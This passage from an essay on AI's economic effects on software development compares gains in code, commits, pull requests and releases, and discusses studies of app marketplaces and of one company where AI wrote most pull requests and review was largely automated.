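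Software passes through several stages before anyone uses it. A developer writes lines of code and saves related changes as a "commit". The developer then submits one or more commits in a "pull request", asking colleagues to review the changes and add them to the project. The team occasionally publishes a new version, or release. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work on their own.

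| Measure | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. These figures fit an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which is lower than any of the economic estimates Davidson mentions. Measures of code, such as Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved, cover an early stage of development and can greatly overstate the effect on finished products.

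The gains shrank again when the software reached its users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations, and they did not study software that companies build for their own use.

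A study of one mid-sized software company shows how an organisation can respond when people become the bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of approved pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had unlimited use of commercial AI tools, so the researchers consider the results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

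The company approached the target only in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, then kept rising with experience. The gains were larger in newer projects and barely appeared in the oldest code. By the end, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's own labels.

Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates at which developers had to undo or repair approved changes stayed flat.

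This is a small example of the reorganisation Davidson expects. When human review became scarce, the company automated much of it instead of letting the shortage stop the work. The flat repair rates suggest quality did not collapse, although some faults take longer than a few months to appear. The doubling that He and colleagues found was in pull requests, not finished products, so it is compatible with the much smaller rise in releases on GitHub.

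Both studies are weak evidence about human-level systems because the AI tools they cover were below that level. People still reviewed code and decided what to release partly because they couldn't trust the tools to do so. A σ of 0.25 means that extra code is a poor substitute for a human reviewer, but a system that matched a skilled professional could do the reviewing itself. In Tadepalli's terms, a human-level system would automate a larger share of the tasks than these tools did, or all of them.

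Neither study varied the number of copies while keeping everything else the same. The tools improved during both studies, and developers chose when to adopt them and how much to use them. On GitHub, the cumulative gain in releases grew as more capable tools arrived, which is what we would expect if AI was taking over some of the later stages. We can't tell from these studies how far the gain would rise if AI took over all of those stages.

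A human-level system could review its own code and publish the result, but some of the delay would remain because customers would still have to find the new apps and want to use them.
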